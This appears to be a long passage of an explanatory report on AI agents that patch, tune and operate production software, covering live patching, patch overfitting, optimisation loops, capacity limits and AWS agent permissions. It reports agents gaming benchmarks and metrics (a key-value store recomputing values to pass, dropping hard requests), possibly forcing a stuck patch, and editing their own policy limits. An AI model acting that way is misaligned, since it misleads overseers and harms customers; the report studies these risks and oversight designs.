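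Linux's built-in method switches each task to the new code separately. It checks the stacks of sleeping tasks and switches those that aren't using the old code, and it switches others as they leave the kernel. The transition usually takes a few seconds. Meanwhile, some tasks run the old code and others run the new. One stuck task can delay the transition indefinitely, although the kernel prompts the remaining tasks every 15 seconds. An agent that loads a live patch therefore shouldn't report success until it has checked that the transition is over.

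An administrator can cancel a stuck transition or, as a last resort, force it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the administrator needs clearance from the patch's distributor before forcing a transition, and afterwards should plan a reboot and apply no more live patches. An agent whose goal is to get a patch applied could easily use the force setting, so it seems wise not to give the agent permission to use it.

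### A payment caught between two formats

Data is the hardest part, because it remains after the function that wrote it is replaced. Suppose the payment service keeps a record of each payment in progress, with an order number and an amount in whole euros. A new version stores the amount in cents, so the shop can charge €25.50.

A customer orders something for €25. The old "authorise" function writes the record (order 7, amount 25), sends a request to the bank and finishes. Before the bank replies, an engineer applies a live patch. No thread is inside the old code, so the stack check passes. When the bank replies, the new "charge" function reads the 25 as cents and charges the customer €0.25. The program doesn't crash or log an error, because the record has the same shape as before and only its meaning has changed.

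To avoid this, the patch has to convert the data when it switches the code. It stops the threads, multiplies every stored amount by 100, redirects both functions and resumes the threads. Order 7 now reads 2500, and the customer pays €25. The patch must convert each record exactly once, because a second conversion would make the charge €2,500. Both functions must also switch together for every thread. If one thread were still running the old "authorise" after the conversion, it might write 40 for a €40 order, and the new code would charge €0.40. A method that moves tasks over one at a time lets old and new code run together in this way, so the patch's author has to plan for it, for example by marking each record with its unit.

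Undoing the patch is worse, because by then another customer may have a payment of €25.50 in progress, stored as 2550, and the old format cannot hold that amount. Even if the engineer restores the old function perfectly, there is no correct value to put in the record. Anyone who promises that an agent can undo its changes has to account for cases like this.

Most security patches are small enough to avoid the problem. Arnold and Kaashoek tested 64 patches covering three years of serious Linux vulnerabilities, and 35 of them changed five lines or fewer. Ksplice applied 56 without any extra code. The other eight changed how the kernel sets up some data or added a field to it, and a programmer had to write about 17 lines for each, usually to update existing records. Even for the 56, a person had to spend seconds or a few minutes reading the patch to confirm that it didn't alter the meaning of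 stored data, because Ksplice cannot check this.

If a patch needs to add a field to a record, the kernel can store the field separately and look it up by the record's address, so the record keeps its old layout. *Shadow Variables*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives the example of a fix that adds a lock to the kernel's records of Wi-Fi stations. A guide for live-patch authors distributed by Debian warns that a patch that builds successfully may not be safe to apply.

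### Languages and programs built for updating

Erlang, a programming language from the telephone industry, makes data conversion a normal part of an upgrade. Erlang/OTP's *Appup Cookbook* describes a server that keeps a list of communication channels, `Chs`. A new version also counts the requests for a channel, so its data becomes the pair `{Chs, N}`. During the upgrade, the server calls the function `code_change`, which turns `Chs` into `{Chs, 0}`. During a downgrade, the same function discards the count, so a later upgrade restarts it from zero. Losing a request count this way is acceptable, but losing a bank balance would not be.

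Each Erlang process has its own data, so it can convert that data without stopping the others. Two versions of a module can run side by side. According to the *Erlang Reference Manual*, a call that names the module as well as the function always goes to the current version, while a process still running the old version may continue to do so. Loading a third version removes the oldest and kills any process still running it. An agent that loads two quick fixes in a row could therefore kill requests that began before the first fix.

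Researchers have taken the same approach with ordinary C programs. Arnold and Kaashoek describe Ginseng, which rewrites a program before it starts so that its functions and data can change later, and expects the programmer to mark safe points for an update. With that preparation, Ginseng updated three server programs through several years' worth of full releases. Ksplice works on unprepared kernels, but Arnold and Kaashoek tested it only on security patches and left full releases to future work.

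None of the agents in the previous section patches a running process. A service with many copies seldom needs live patching, which also raises questions about data that are hard to answer from telemetry.

### ClearView repaired programs without asking

Long before language models could write code, a research system called ClearView patched running programs automatically. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes the system, which worked on compiled Windows programs without their source code and added and removed patches without a restart or a person's approval.

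ClearView first monitored a program during normal runs and learned rules that always held, for example that a certain text length was never below one. Monitors then looked for writes outside a block of memory and jumps to code the program should not run. In one attack on the Firefox browser, a web page made the text length negative. A copying routine treated the negative number as a huge positive one and wrote far beyond the space available. The monitor shut Firefox down before the attacker's code could run.

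ClearView then added checks on the rules that applied near the failure. After two more attacks, the checks had shown that the rule about the length was broken only during attacks, so ClearView installed a patch that set the length to 1 whenever it was lower. Firefox kept working through the fourth attack. If a patch failed or made the program crash, ClearView ranked it lower and tried another.

The US defence research agency DARPA hired a security company, Sparta, to attack ClearView in February 2008. Sparta's eleven engineers had ClearView's source code and its developers' list of weaknesses. They prepared ten ways to take over Firefox, and ClearView blocked all ten. For seven of them, it also found patches that kept the browser running. After the exercise, the developers got it to patch two more, one by changing a setting and one by giving it more examples to learn from. The tenth needed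 a rule about the sum of several lengths, which ClearView couldn't express. ClearView needed between four and twelve attacks to find each successful patch, and Live Science's *Computers Get Self-Healing Software* gives an average time of about five minutes. Perkins and colleagues quote a figure of 28 days, on average, for human maintainers to develop and distribute a fix for this kind of error.

The test was hostile but narrow. ClearView protected an old version of one browser. It had learned its rules from twelve web pages that its developers picked to exercise features with known vulnerabilities, and it had studied only the parts of the program related to those features. A company that installed it on a payment service would not know in advance which parts to study.

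### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

ClearView evaluated a patch by whether the program kept running. Sparta used a stricter test, checking whether the patched browser displayed 57 ordinary web pages exactly as the unpatched one did. It found no differences, and it couldn't find any legitimate input that the final patched version handled wrongly.

But a patch can meet this standard without making the program do what it should. For the negative text length, the fix by Firefox's programmers logs an error and copies nothing, while ClearView's patch sets the length to one and copies something anyway. The browser survives in both cases, but with ClearView's patch it goes on working with meaningless text. At least four of ClearView's nine patches do make the program behave as it should. The programmers' fix isn't always better for users, either. For a fault in an extension to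 the GIF image format, they removed support for the extension, while ClearView's patch blocked the attack and still displayed the image.

Researchers call it overfitting when a patch satisfies the tests without repairing the fault in general. Tests cover a small sample of what a program may meet, and many different programs give the right answers on that sample. Suppose a patch breaks one legitimate web page in a thousand. If a tester picks 57 pages at random, the chance that all of them work is

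$$0.999^{57} \approx 0.94,$$

so the patch will probably pass. Users who open a million pages a day will then run into about a thousand broken ones. Sparta chose its pages to cover a range of features, which should catch more than a random choice would, but the difficulty remains.

Any program that searches for a patch until the tests pass will tend to find the easiest way to pass them, and the easiest way to stop a function from crashing is often to skip it. A language model can do better because it can read the code, the comments and the error report, and infer something about what the function is for, but its wrong patches can also be more plausible. A reviewer would probably notice if ClearView's patch turned a length of −5 into 1, but would be much more likely to approve a wrong patch that had neat code, a sensible name and a convincing explanation.

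Newer systems use evidence from production to judge a repair. Gao and colleagues published OrcaRepair in 2026, and Zhao and colleagues say in their survey that it ties its code changes to observable fault signatures. They exclude most coding agents from the survey but name OrcaRepair as the kind that belongs in it, because it starts from operational evidence and checks the proposed change against an operational outcome. For the payment service, the signature might be memory use that climbs steadily after each restart, and a good patch would have to make it level off.

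This is a better test than the absence of a crash, because it checks for the fault that customers met. It can still mislead. A patch that switched off the cache would flatten the memory curve but slow every payment, and a patch that stopped the program from logging an error would remove the error from the logs without fixing it. So an agent should check both that the signature has gone and that the service still does its job, for example that it completes as many payments as before. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction about server-repair scripts written by language models. Tests show that the scripts work, but not that they are safe to run in production. OrcaRepair isn't among the 22 systems whose authority they audited, and it is better read as progress in judging patches than as evidence that an agent can deploy them alone.

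### Security patches, and who installs them

Security flaws suit automatic repair because there is often a clear first test: an attack that worked before the patch must fail afterwards. Arnold and Kaashoek ran this test on the vulnerabilities for which they could find working attack code, and also stress-tested the patched kernel.

DARPA applied the idea on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Team Atlanta won the final, which ended in August 2025. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for flaws of this kind. A patch had to stop the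 attack and leave the program's tests passing, so it could still overfit, meaning that it could pass these checks without correctly fixing the flaw.

Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent built on its Gemini models, in October 2025. The company said CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over the previous six months, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. CodeMender checks its patches with tests, program analysis and a second model that looks for unwanted changes in behaviour. Google's researchers also reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, which was still feasible at about three patches a week.

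In both cases the agent only proposes a change to the source code. The maintainers of the open-source project decide whether to accept it. If they do, they publish a new version, which each company that uses the software has to approve and install through its own pipeline. Writing patches faster doesn't shorten any of these steps. If an agent writes a fix in 45 minutes and the rest of the process takes three weeks, attackers have three weeks to read the published change, work out what it repairs and attack machines that still run the old version.

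## How do agents optimise a system that is not broken?

Agents also change working software to make it faster or cheaper to run, without waiting for an alarm. The agent measures the system, proposes a change to its code, configuration or capacity, tries the change on part of the traffic, and keeps it only if the results improve. It then repeats the process. In most documented cases a person approves the change before it reaches users, but one agent at Meta reconfigures live services every three days. The hardest part is deciding what the agent should improve, because capacity that seems wasted in normal operation may be needed when something fails.

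### A loop with no natural end

An incident is over when the service recovers, but a healthy service could always be a little faster or cheaper. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what counts as an improvement and when the agent should stop looking. For example, an agent trying to cut the cost of the online shop's payment service might measure how much memory each payment uses, propose a smaller allowance, send 5% of payments to copies of the service with that allowance, and compare their speed, errors and cost with those of the other copies.

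*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out rules for agents that change themselves, and the rules also suit this loop. The agent freezes each candidate change before testing it. A candidate that passes the offline tests gets a canary release with limited traffic and permissions, and becomes permanent only if it meets criteria fixed beforehand. If the agent adjusts the change during the canary, the adjusted version normally counts as a new candidate, because otherwise the agent could test one version and keep another. The canary also needs a written stopping condition and somebody with the authority to stop it.

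Agents can suggest changes faster than they can test them. SysInsight, the database tuner in *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026), suggests a new configuration in about 26 seconds, after roughly two days of preparation for each version of the database. Testing a suggestion can take hours or days of real traffic, and some customers may get worse service in the meantime. An agent should therefore stop when further gains look unlikely. According to *AgenticDB* (2026), an earlier tuner called AgentTune runs a fixed number of trials, while AgenticDB can decide to continue, move from database settings to operating-system settings, or stop.

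### Changes that people approve first

The best-known result comes from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which introduced an agent in which Gemini models write candidate programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The agent found a better rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs even if most of its processors are idle, and the new rule leaves fewer machines in that state.

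The rule is short enough to check by hand. For each machine with room for a job, let $c$ be the share of its free processors that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg prefers the highest score. The two fractions add up to least when $c = m$, so the rule favours machines whose processors and memory will run out together. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. One with 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free scores about −9, because the job would leave 18 processors with only 2 gigabytes between them.

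AlphaEvolve's candidate rules were scored in a simulator on records of past workloads, not on working data centres. Before introducing the winning rule everywhere, Google tested it on recent data that the search had not used. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and "continuously recovers" 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The saving is continuous, but it comes from one rule that the agent found offline and people deployed.

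Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's own account of its product, reports that the system improved how the Spanner database reorganises its files, which cut the data written to storage per request by 20%. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months.

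Meta (2026) describes using agents to help reduce the computing power its services need. A detection tool, FBDetect, finds thousands of performance regressions a week, some as small as 0.005%, far too small to set off an ordinary alarm. After conventional methods have traced a regression to a code change, an agent writes a fix and sends it as a pull request to the change's author for review. Previously, engineers either rolled back the change or ignored the regression. Engineers can also ask an agent to implement a known idea for saving resources.

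Meta says automated diagnosis can cut about ten hours of investigation to about 30 minutes. The programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, but it ran for years before Meta added the agents, and Meta doesn't say how much of the saving came from them.

*Herschel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's system for tuning its language-model servers. Probes attach to a running server, typically record it for 30 seconds and detach without a restart. Over six months, the system collected about 17,000 recordings, 23% of which matched a known pattern of inefficiency. Agents then write a fix and test it on 8 to 32 processors. Experts review the fix, and it goes through a canary release before wider use.

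In one 25-second recording, the processors were idle for 13.8 seconds, waiting for commands. The server created storage objects before sending out each piece of work, although the work needed them only at the end. Creating them in parallel raised throughput by 3.3% for that model on short inputs. The gain was much smaller than the idle time might suggest, which is a good reason to measure the effect of a fix as well as the idle time.

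Vendors claim much larger savings. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, the tuning company Akamas reports average cost reductions of 50 to 70% from adjusting its customers' Java runtime settings. The article gives no failure rates from before and after the changes.

### Changes that agents apply themselves

The clearest case of an agent optimising a production system without asking for approval comes from Meta's recommendation services. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that divides a fixed budget among the sources from which a video service draws its suggestions. Every three days, the agent checks how each source is performing, reviews its last three decisions and their effects, and proposes a new division. A conventional program scales the proposal back if it would exceed the budget, and the system then applies it. A person supervises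 but does not approve each change, which makes this bounded autonomous action.

The first proposal had little effect. In the second round, the agent moved the budget more aggressively but overcorrected, and the measured effect was neutral. After several more cycles, an experiment on millions of users showed 0.16% more viewing sessions and 0.15% more watch time at no extra serving cost.

On another service, the agent decided how much computing to use for each group of users. Azhar and colleagues report savings worth millions of dollars a year in the first round. In the second round, the agent extended the change to more groups and increased the savings by 44%, with no statistically significant change in engagement. But steady engagement on ordinary days is weak evidence of what would happen during a surge of traffic or after the loss of a data centre.

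Agents can also tune a running machine's operating system. *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) let a language model adjust up to 41 Linux settings while programs ran, and checked every value before applying it. Performance rose by an average of 72.5% over the default settings. The 13 workloads kept running during the changes, but they were benchmarks, so no customer depended on them.

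### Measuring the wrong thing

An optimiser improves the metric it is given, so a poorly chosen metric can make the service worse. Liargkovas and colleagues showed this with MLOS, an older tuner that doesn't use a language model. They had it tune a database using either instructions completed per processor cycle or cache misses, both plausible signs of speed. The slowest 1% of requests then took twice as long as when MLOS tuned for response time directly.

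In another test, MLOS set a processor's minimum speed above its maximum. The program's 99th-percentile response time rose from 1.4 to 15 milliseconds. Monitoring only the number of requests served would have missed this, because the program still served about 498,000 a second, against a normal 500,000.

Language models may avoid settings that make no sense, but they can still make a system worse. *MorphSched* (2026) warns that agents writing schedulers, the programs that share out processor time, tend to improve one metric while making the whole system less responsive. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) found that an agent given only a request for a basic scheduler took 33 minutes and $6 to write one, and that the result often made performance worse.

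### How much capacity is spare?

Suppose the shop's payment service can handle 100 requests a second and receives 70. An agent that looks for unused capacity will find 30. If requests arrive at random, take varying times and wait in a single queue, the mean response time is

$$W = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{load}},$$

so it is now 1/30 of a second, or 33 milliseconds. Cutting capacity to 78 saves 22% of the servers and raises the mean to 1/8 of a second, or 125 milliseconds. At a capacity of 70 there is no stable queue. Random bursts build up a backlog that the service never has the spare capacity to clear, and the wait keeps growing.

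A customer may not notice 125 milliseconds. The cut does more harm when conditions change. If four sites share the capacity equally, losing one removes a quarter of it.

| Total capacity | Normal load (70) | Load rises 10% (77) | One site fails (load 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 ms | 43 ms | 200 ms |
| 85 | 67 ms | 125 ms | No stable queue |
| 78 | 125 ms | 1,000 ms | No stable queue |
| 70 | No stable queue | No stable queue | No stable queue |

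To survive the loss of a site, the remaining three quarters of capacity must exceed 70 requests a second, so the total has to be above 93.3. The shop therefore has fewer than seven requests a second to spare, although its charts show 30. Real traffic doesn't follow the formula exactly, but response times climb steeply as a service approaches its limit. An agent that learns only from quiet weeks would count the cut to 78 as a success every day until a site failed.

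A false reading can have the same effect as a bad objective. On 14 December 2020, Google's quota manager, a conventional automated system rather than an AI agent, reduced the storage available to the service that identifies users. Parts of an old system had wrongly reported the service's usage as zero, IT World Canada explains. The service's database could no longer accept updates, and within minutes Google was rejecting logins because account data was out of date. The outage lasted 47 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. Taking back unused storage was a sensible goal, but a reading of zero for a service that millions of people were using should have stopped the process.

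### Why a trial can mislead

Traffic varies with the hour, the weekday and the season. The ranking optimiser in *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) observes each setting for 3.5 hours and completes about six rounds a day without human intervention, so each round covers only part of the daily cycle. If an agent tried the shop's capacity cut at night, when only 30 requests a second arrive, the mean response time would rise from 14 to 21 milliseconds and the cut would look almost harmless. Splitting traffic at random between the old and new settings stops an agent from mistaking a quiet hour for an improvement, but it does not show how the new setting performs at hours outside the trial. Comparing one period with the next is even riskier, because the first may be three weekdays and the second a weekend, and another controller may be changing the same system.

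Some effects appear only when everyone gets the change. Suppose each payment makes 10 database queries, and a new version responds faster by making 15 at once. With 70 payments a second, the old version sends 700 queries a second to a database that can handle 1,000. In a trial on 5% of payments, the total rises to about 718 queries a second. At full scale it would be 1,050, and the database would fail. Comparing the two groups in the trial would not reveal the danger, because both use the same database and would slow down together.

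Testers can look for such effects before release. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes tests that begin on a few processors and end with a complete copy of the system. On that copy, engineers check whether interactive users still get their share when agents compete with them. Engineers still have to guess what future traffic will look like.

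A bad trial can also spoil the next one. Liargkovas and colleagues found that a setting can create a backlog that persists after the tuner removes the setting. An agent that then tests the previous setting may conclude that it is slow too.

Metrics also improve when the system does less. If 90 payments take 30 milliseconds and 10 difficult ones take a second, the mean is 127 milliseconds. A version that immediately rejects the difficult ones and leaves them out of the figures lowers the mean to 30. Ordinary cost-cutting can involve less obvious cases. Meta advises its agent that a regression caused by logging can be fixed by "increasing sampling", which presumably means recording a smaller share of events. Robusta, which sells operations agents, claims that changing one log line cut a large customer's logging bill by 20%, TechTarget reports. Either change may be sensible, but the missing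 lines could be the ones an investigator needs in the next incident. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar trap in code, where a calculation whose result is never used may still update something the program needs later.

### Limits, held-out traffic and expiry dates

One remedy is to make reliability a hard limit that no saving can outweigh. If an agent combines cost and response time into a single score, a large enough saving will justify slow payments. Instead, the shop could tell the agent to cut costs only if 99% of payments would still finish within half a second with one site down. The agent at Meta has a hard limit on cost, which a separate program enforces. But a limit covers only the conditions it specifies. A ceiling of 150 milliseconds on the mean response time would allow the cut to 78 if it didn't also cover the loss of a site. A limit also depends on correct readings, as Google's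 quota manager showed.

Another is to leave a small, random share of users on the old settings for months. An agent that runs many trials will accept some useless changes by luck. At six trials a day, if one useless change in twenty passes, about two get through every week. Comparing the held-out users with everyone else shows whether the accepted changes have helped overall and over more than one season. Small services may have too little traffic to detect an effect as small as Meta's. Held-out users also share databases and networks with the rest, so the comparison misses damage that reaches both groups. It also doesn't show how the system would handle a failure that hasn't happened yet.

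The shop can also put an expiry date on each change, so that the old setting returns unless a new test supports the change. This suits a system whose best settings keep changing, because it stops optimisations from lasting long after the traffic that justified them has gone. However, a change can do harm before it expires, and going back may be dangerous if the old setting no longer suits the load. An expiry date also does not ensure that anyone looks at the evidence. Google's quota system had a grace period before it enforced its limits in 2020, but the false reading was still there when the period ended.

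## What remains of the line between development and operations?

Agents have removed much of the handover between writing software and running it. A single product can now review a release before deployment, investigate the alarm if the release fails and propose a repair. But development and operations are still distinct activities. Only production has real customers and live data, reverting code does not bring back a payment sent to the wrong account, and most companies still want a person to approve changes to a running system. The old boundary separated people, release stages, kinds of object, environments, permissions and records, and agents have blurred some of these separations far more than others.

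### One agent on both sides of a release

AWS DevOps Agent, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), started as an operations tool. Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025) announced it alongside a coding agent, Kiro, and a security agent, so development, security and operations each had a separate agent. AWS (2026) made it generally available on 31 March, mainly to investigate incidents. TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles* reports that in June the company previewed a second role for the agent, release management, in which it tests code before the code reaches production.

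If the online shop used both roles, the agent would first read the proposed change to the payment service. According to AWS, it compares a change with the company's standards, looks for other repositories that depend on the code, and builds and runs the software in a separate environment. It then writes tests for the risks it finds and runs them on a production-like copy. In its report, it recommends anything from a standard deployment to blocking the release. After release, the same product investigates alarms, proposes mitigations and suggests how to prevent similar incidents.

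Deriv, a trading platform, says in a testimonial on AWS's product page that one such review caught a memory leak in a long-running service, the kind of fault that stopped the shop's payments. The testimonial doesn't give the number of leaks the agent missed or how often it blocked a sound release.

AWS extended the product again at re:Invent in December 2026. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, an automatically generated news alert, reports that AWS Ops Agent, the "next evolution" of DevOps Agent, is generally available. The agent reviews changes before they reach production and helps investigate and resolve issues. Networking and financial operations features are in preview. The new name drops "Dev", but the agent still works both before and after release.

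### Authors and operators

At the same conference, AWS engineer Marc Brooker asked what a single developer can now do. By his own figures, reported in Infobae's *Un solo desarrollador ya puede hacer el trabajo de un equipo entero* (2026), he wrote about 77,000 lines of code in 2016, his best year of writing by hand, and more than 300,000 in 2026 with coding agents. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and somebody has to look after the code for as long as it runs. AWS wants agents to take on that work too. In the new version of Amplify, its service for building and hosting applications, a developer can ask agents in ordinary language to set up the database, logins and deployment, which specialists used to do.

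One person can both develop and operate a small application. Google expects a different change in large systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want reliability engineers to stop responding to most incidents themselves. The engineers would instead set limits on what agents may do, check the examples used to test the agents, and review designs and policies rather than individual lines of code.

The argument for having engineers set limits for agents, instead of reviewing every change, is the volume of changes. A team that reviews 100 changes a week at 20 minutes each spends about 33 hours on them. Four times as many changes would take 133 hours, the full-time work of more than three people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect tired reviewers to approve changes without reading them properly long before that point. But engineers have learned where limits belong largely by dealing with failures,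 and if agents handle the failures, engineers may lose that skill.

The separation that used to exist between people has partly returned between agents. Google requires that the agent writing the code be isolated from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the result, because an agent that misunderstands a requirement will write tests with the same misunderstanding. AWS describes a similar arrangement for financial companies, in which Kiro, a security agent and DevOps Agent do different jobs in one pipeline, with human approval.

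ResolveAI, which sells operations agents, argues that running software is a distinct skill that needs its own models. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but the view has some merit, because an operator works from incomplete telemetry on a system that keeps changing, while a programmer can rerun a failing test and get the same failure. Google trains its models further on its internal tools, production principles and common failures, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues say this makes them significantly more accurate, though they give no figure. However, the Kiro team found that a written rule about testing competing explanations helped its triage agent more than any better model did. That suggests instructions and tools around a general model can provide much of the skill. A fair test would give a specialised and a general model the same evidence, tools and permissions.

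People remain responsible in all these arrangements. AWS calls designing the environment in which agents build software "frontier engineering", and MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* reports that developers remain responsible for the results. A developer who delegates both writing and operating software therefore answers for code and operational work that nobody may have examined closely.

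### Before and after release

Tests used to mark the end of development. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, explain why passing them settles less than it seems to. A coding agent revises an implementation $P$ until an evaluator $E$, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass.}$$

Here $R$ stands for the written requirements and $M$ for the assumptions about the environment where the program will run. Both are approximations. The requirements leave out some of what people want, which Krentsel and colleagues call the requirement gap, and the assumptions leave out some of what production is like, which they call the model gap.

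In the main example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under each name. The agent made the store six times faster, and it still passed every correctness test. But the benchmark used predictable values, and the agent's program recalculated them on request instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users put in it (a requirement gap), and real users don't supply predictable values (a model gap). Random values in the benchmark would have narrowed the model gap but left the requirement unwritten. Even a mathematical proof that the program met its requirements would have left both gaps open, because a proof takes the requirements $R$ and the model $M$ as given.

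The shop's cache could pass the checks in the same way. If the requirements limit response time but not memory, and the tests run for ten minutes, a leak that takes twelve hours to fill the memory violates no requirement and won't cause a failure during the tests.

The strongest reason for one agent to work on both sides of a release is that it can carry what it learns from a failure back into the tests. Zenchef, which makes software for restaurants, asked AWS DevOps Agent about a failing connection to a partner. The agent found that a new version of the code couldn't handle a value already in the database. Adding that value to the test data would be a useful next step. AWS's agent does make suggestions of this kind. After firewall faults, for example, it can recommend new checks in the pipeline that releases firewall rules, according to Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator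 for firewall incidents* (2026).

Software can also go wrong after release without anyone changing it. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs well on a graphics processor until a driver update reduces the available memory. Acceptance before deployment is therefore always provisional, and they conclude that behaviour in production is the final test of generated code.

They are right about what counts as evidence, but faults found in production can harm customers. If a test charges a card twice, an engineer can just delete a row, but in production a customer loses money and may have gone elsewhere by the time of the refund. Krentsel and colleagues accept this, and want companies to treat generated software as possibly compromised and limit the harm it can do. They also keep people in charge of the important judgments, since extra reviewing agents don't help much if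 they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

### Code, settings and prompts

A payment can fail because of a bug, a wrong time limit or a firewall rule. These used to belong to different teams, but an agent that can read all of them can investigate the fault regardless of which team owns it. The agent also adds new objects, mainly prompts and written skills. Since August 2026, AWS customers have been able to define DevOps Agent's skills and custom agents in the same kinds of file that describe servers and networks, according to AWS's *What's new*, the product's change log. A company can then review a new prompt and release it through a pipeline, as it would code.

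Prompts still need a different kind of test. Suppose the old prompt leads an agent to the right cause in 90% of cases and a new one in only 80%. If the team tries the new prompt on five cases, the chance that all five succeed is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

so a worse prompt gets through one time in three. A piece of ordinary code that gives the right answer to five inputs may be wrong on a sixth, but it will usually at least give the same five answers tomorrow.

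DevOps Agent's behaviour can also change without a release. It stores what it learns about a company's systems as memories, and since September it has recorded a "reflection" when a user corrects an investigation, to avoid repeating the mistake. Two agents that started from identical, reviewed files may investigate the same alarm differently a month later, so somebody has to review their memories as well as the files.

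Policies that limit an agent's actions need the firmest separation from the agent, because an agent that could edit them could remove its own limits. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service previewed at re:Invent that turns plain-language instructions into rules that software checks separately from the model. This keeps the model from bypassing a rule through its own reasoning, but the translation from plain language can still be wrong, so a person has to check that the rule means what its author intended.

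### Test copies and production

Agents need a realistic place to test changes. Database branching, another AWS preview, gives an agent an isolated version of a production database and masks sensitive data. On such a branch, an agent could try converting the shop's payment amounts from euros to cents and find that some records fail, without affecting real payments.

A copy starts going out of date immediately. At 500 payment calls a second, the live service handles another 300,000 in ten minutes, and the branch contains none of them. Masking may also remove the fault, for instance if an unusual character in a customer's name breaks the program and the mask replaces the name. The database is only part of the environment, and the bank on the other end of a payment isn't copied, so an engineer must either simulate it or make sure the test can't reach it. If the copied settings still point to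 the real bank, the test will charge real cards.

### Permission to change things

Vendors have kept the line in permissions more distinct than any other. In its guidance on limiting DevOps Agent's access, AWS tells customers to grant only read permissions. In August 2026, however, AWS introduced "directed actions", which let the agent change a customer's systems. They are off by default, and *What's new* defines them as operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made set of permissions for these actions, also refers to "operator-approved mutations". This is approved action, in the terms used for degrees of authority.

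Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* quotes AWS's account of how approval works. The customer creates a role that sets the agent's maximum permissions, but the agent never receives them all at once. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues credentials for only that operation on those resources. The operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains. In the shop, an engineer who approved more memory for the payment service would not also be giving the agent access to the customer database. An approved action can still be unwise, since more memory would postpone the shop's failure without repairing the leak.

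Customers can separately choose whether the agent can only read their code on GitHub or also change it. If a company lets the agent change both the code and the running system, the agent still needs a person's approval to change the running system. That person then provides much of the remaining separation of duties.

AWS logs every directed action so that it can be attributed to the operator who approved it, while Google gives each agent its own identity, attributes actions to that identity, and reserves some actions for people. An investigator needs to know both which agent chose an action and whether anyone approved it. At re:Invent, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, which should help investigators identify the agent.

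### When the repository and the running system disagree

A company keeps its code and many of its settings in a repository, which records each change and who made it. The repository is the record of what should be running, but what is actually running can differ from it, which engineers call drift.

Agents can create drift quickly. Suppose the repository sets a memory limit of 4 gigabytes for each copy of the payment service, and at 3 a.m. an agent raises the limit to 8 directly in the running system. Payments recover. At 10 a.m. the team releases an unrelated change to the checkout page, and the pipeline applies the repository's settings, which returns the limit to 4. That afternoon the service fails again because of a release that contains nothing about memory.

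A controller may undo the fix much sooner. If the agent edits the declaration that Kubernetes enforces, Kubernetes will apply the new value. But many companies add a second controller that compares that declaration with the repository. Argo CD, a widely used example, automatically restores the repository's value if the team has turned on self-healing. An agent without information about the second controller may treat its fix as failed, apply it again and get stuck in a loop.

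Drift can also mislead the diagnosis, because an agent that reads the newest code in the repository may be reading a version that nobody has deployed yet. Written descriptions of a change may match neither the repository nor the deployed code. TP ICAP, a financial company testing AWS's release reviews, says that the agent read the code changes and found changes and dependencies that were missing from the change tickets, including some that could have affected other services.

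The usual remedy is GitOps, named after the version-control system Git, in which every change is made in the repository first and a controller then applies it to production. The fix survives the next release, other engineers can see it, and the team can reverse it by restoring the earlier text. But this process is slower. If an agent needs one minute to write a change, a reviewer 15 to respond, the automatic checks five, and the controller three to apply it, the steps add up to 24 minutes.

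| Route | Minutes until the fix takes effect | What happens at the next release |
|---|---|---|
| Running system only | 1 | The fix disappears |
| Repository first, with human review | 24 | The fix stays |
| Repository first, no review for permitted kinds of change | 9 | The fix stays |
| Running system first, repository straight afterwards | 1 | The fix stays if somebody has merged the second change |

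A service with a 99.9% availability target has a monthly error budget of 43 minutes, and 24 minutes of total outage use more than half of it. At 99.99% the budget is 4.3 minutes, so even the nine-minute route is too slow.

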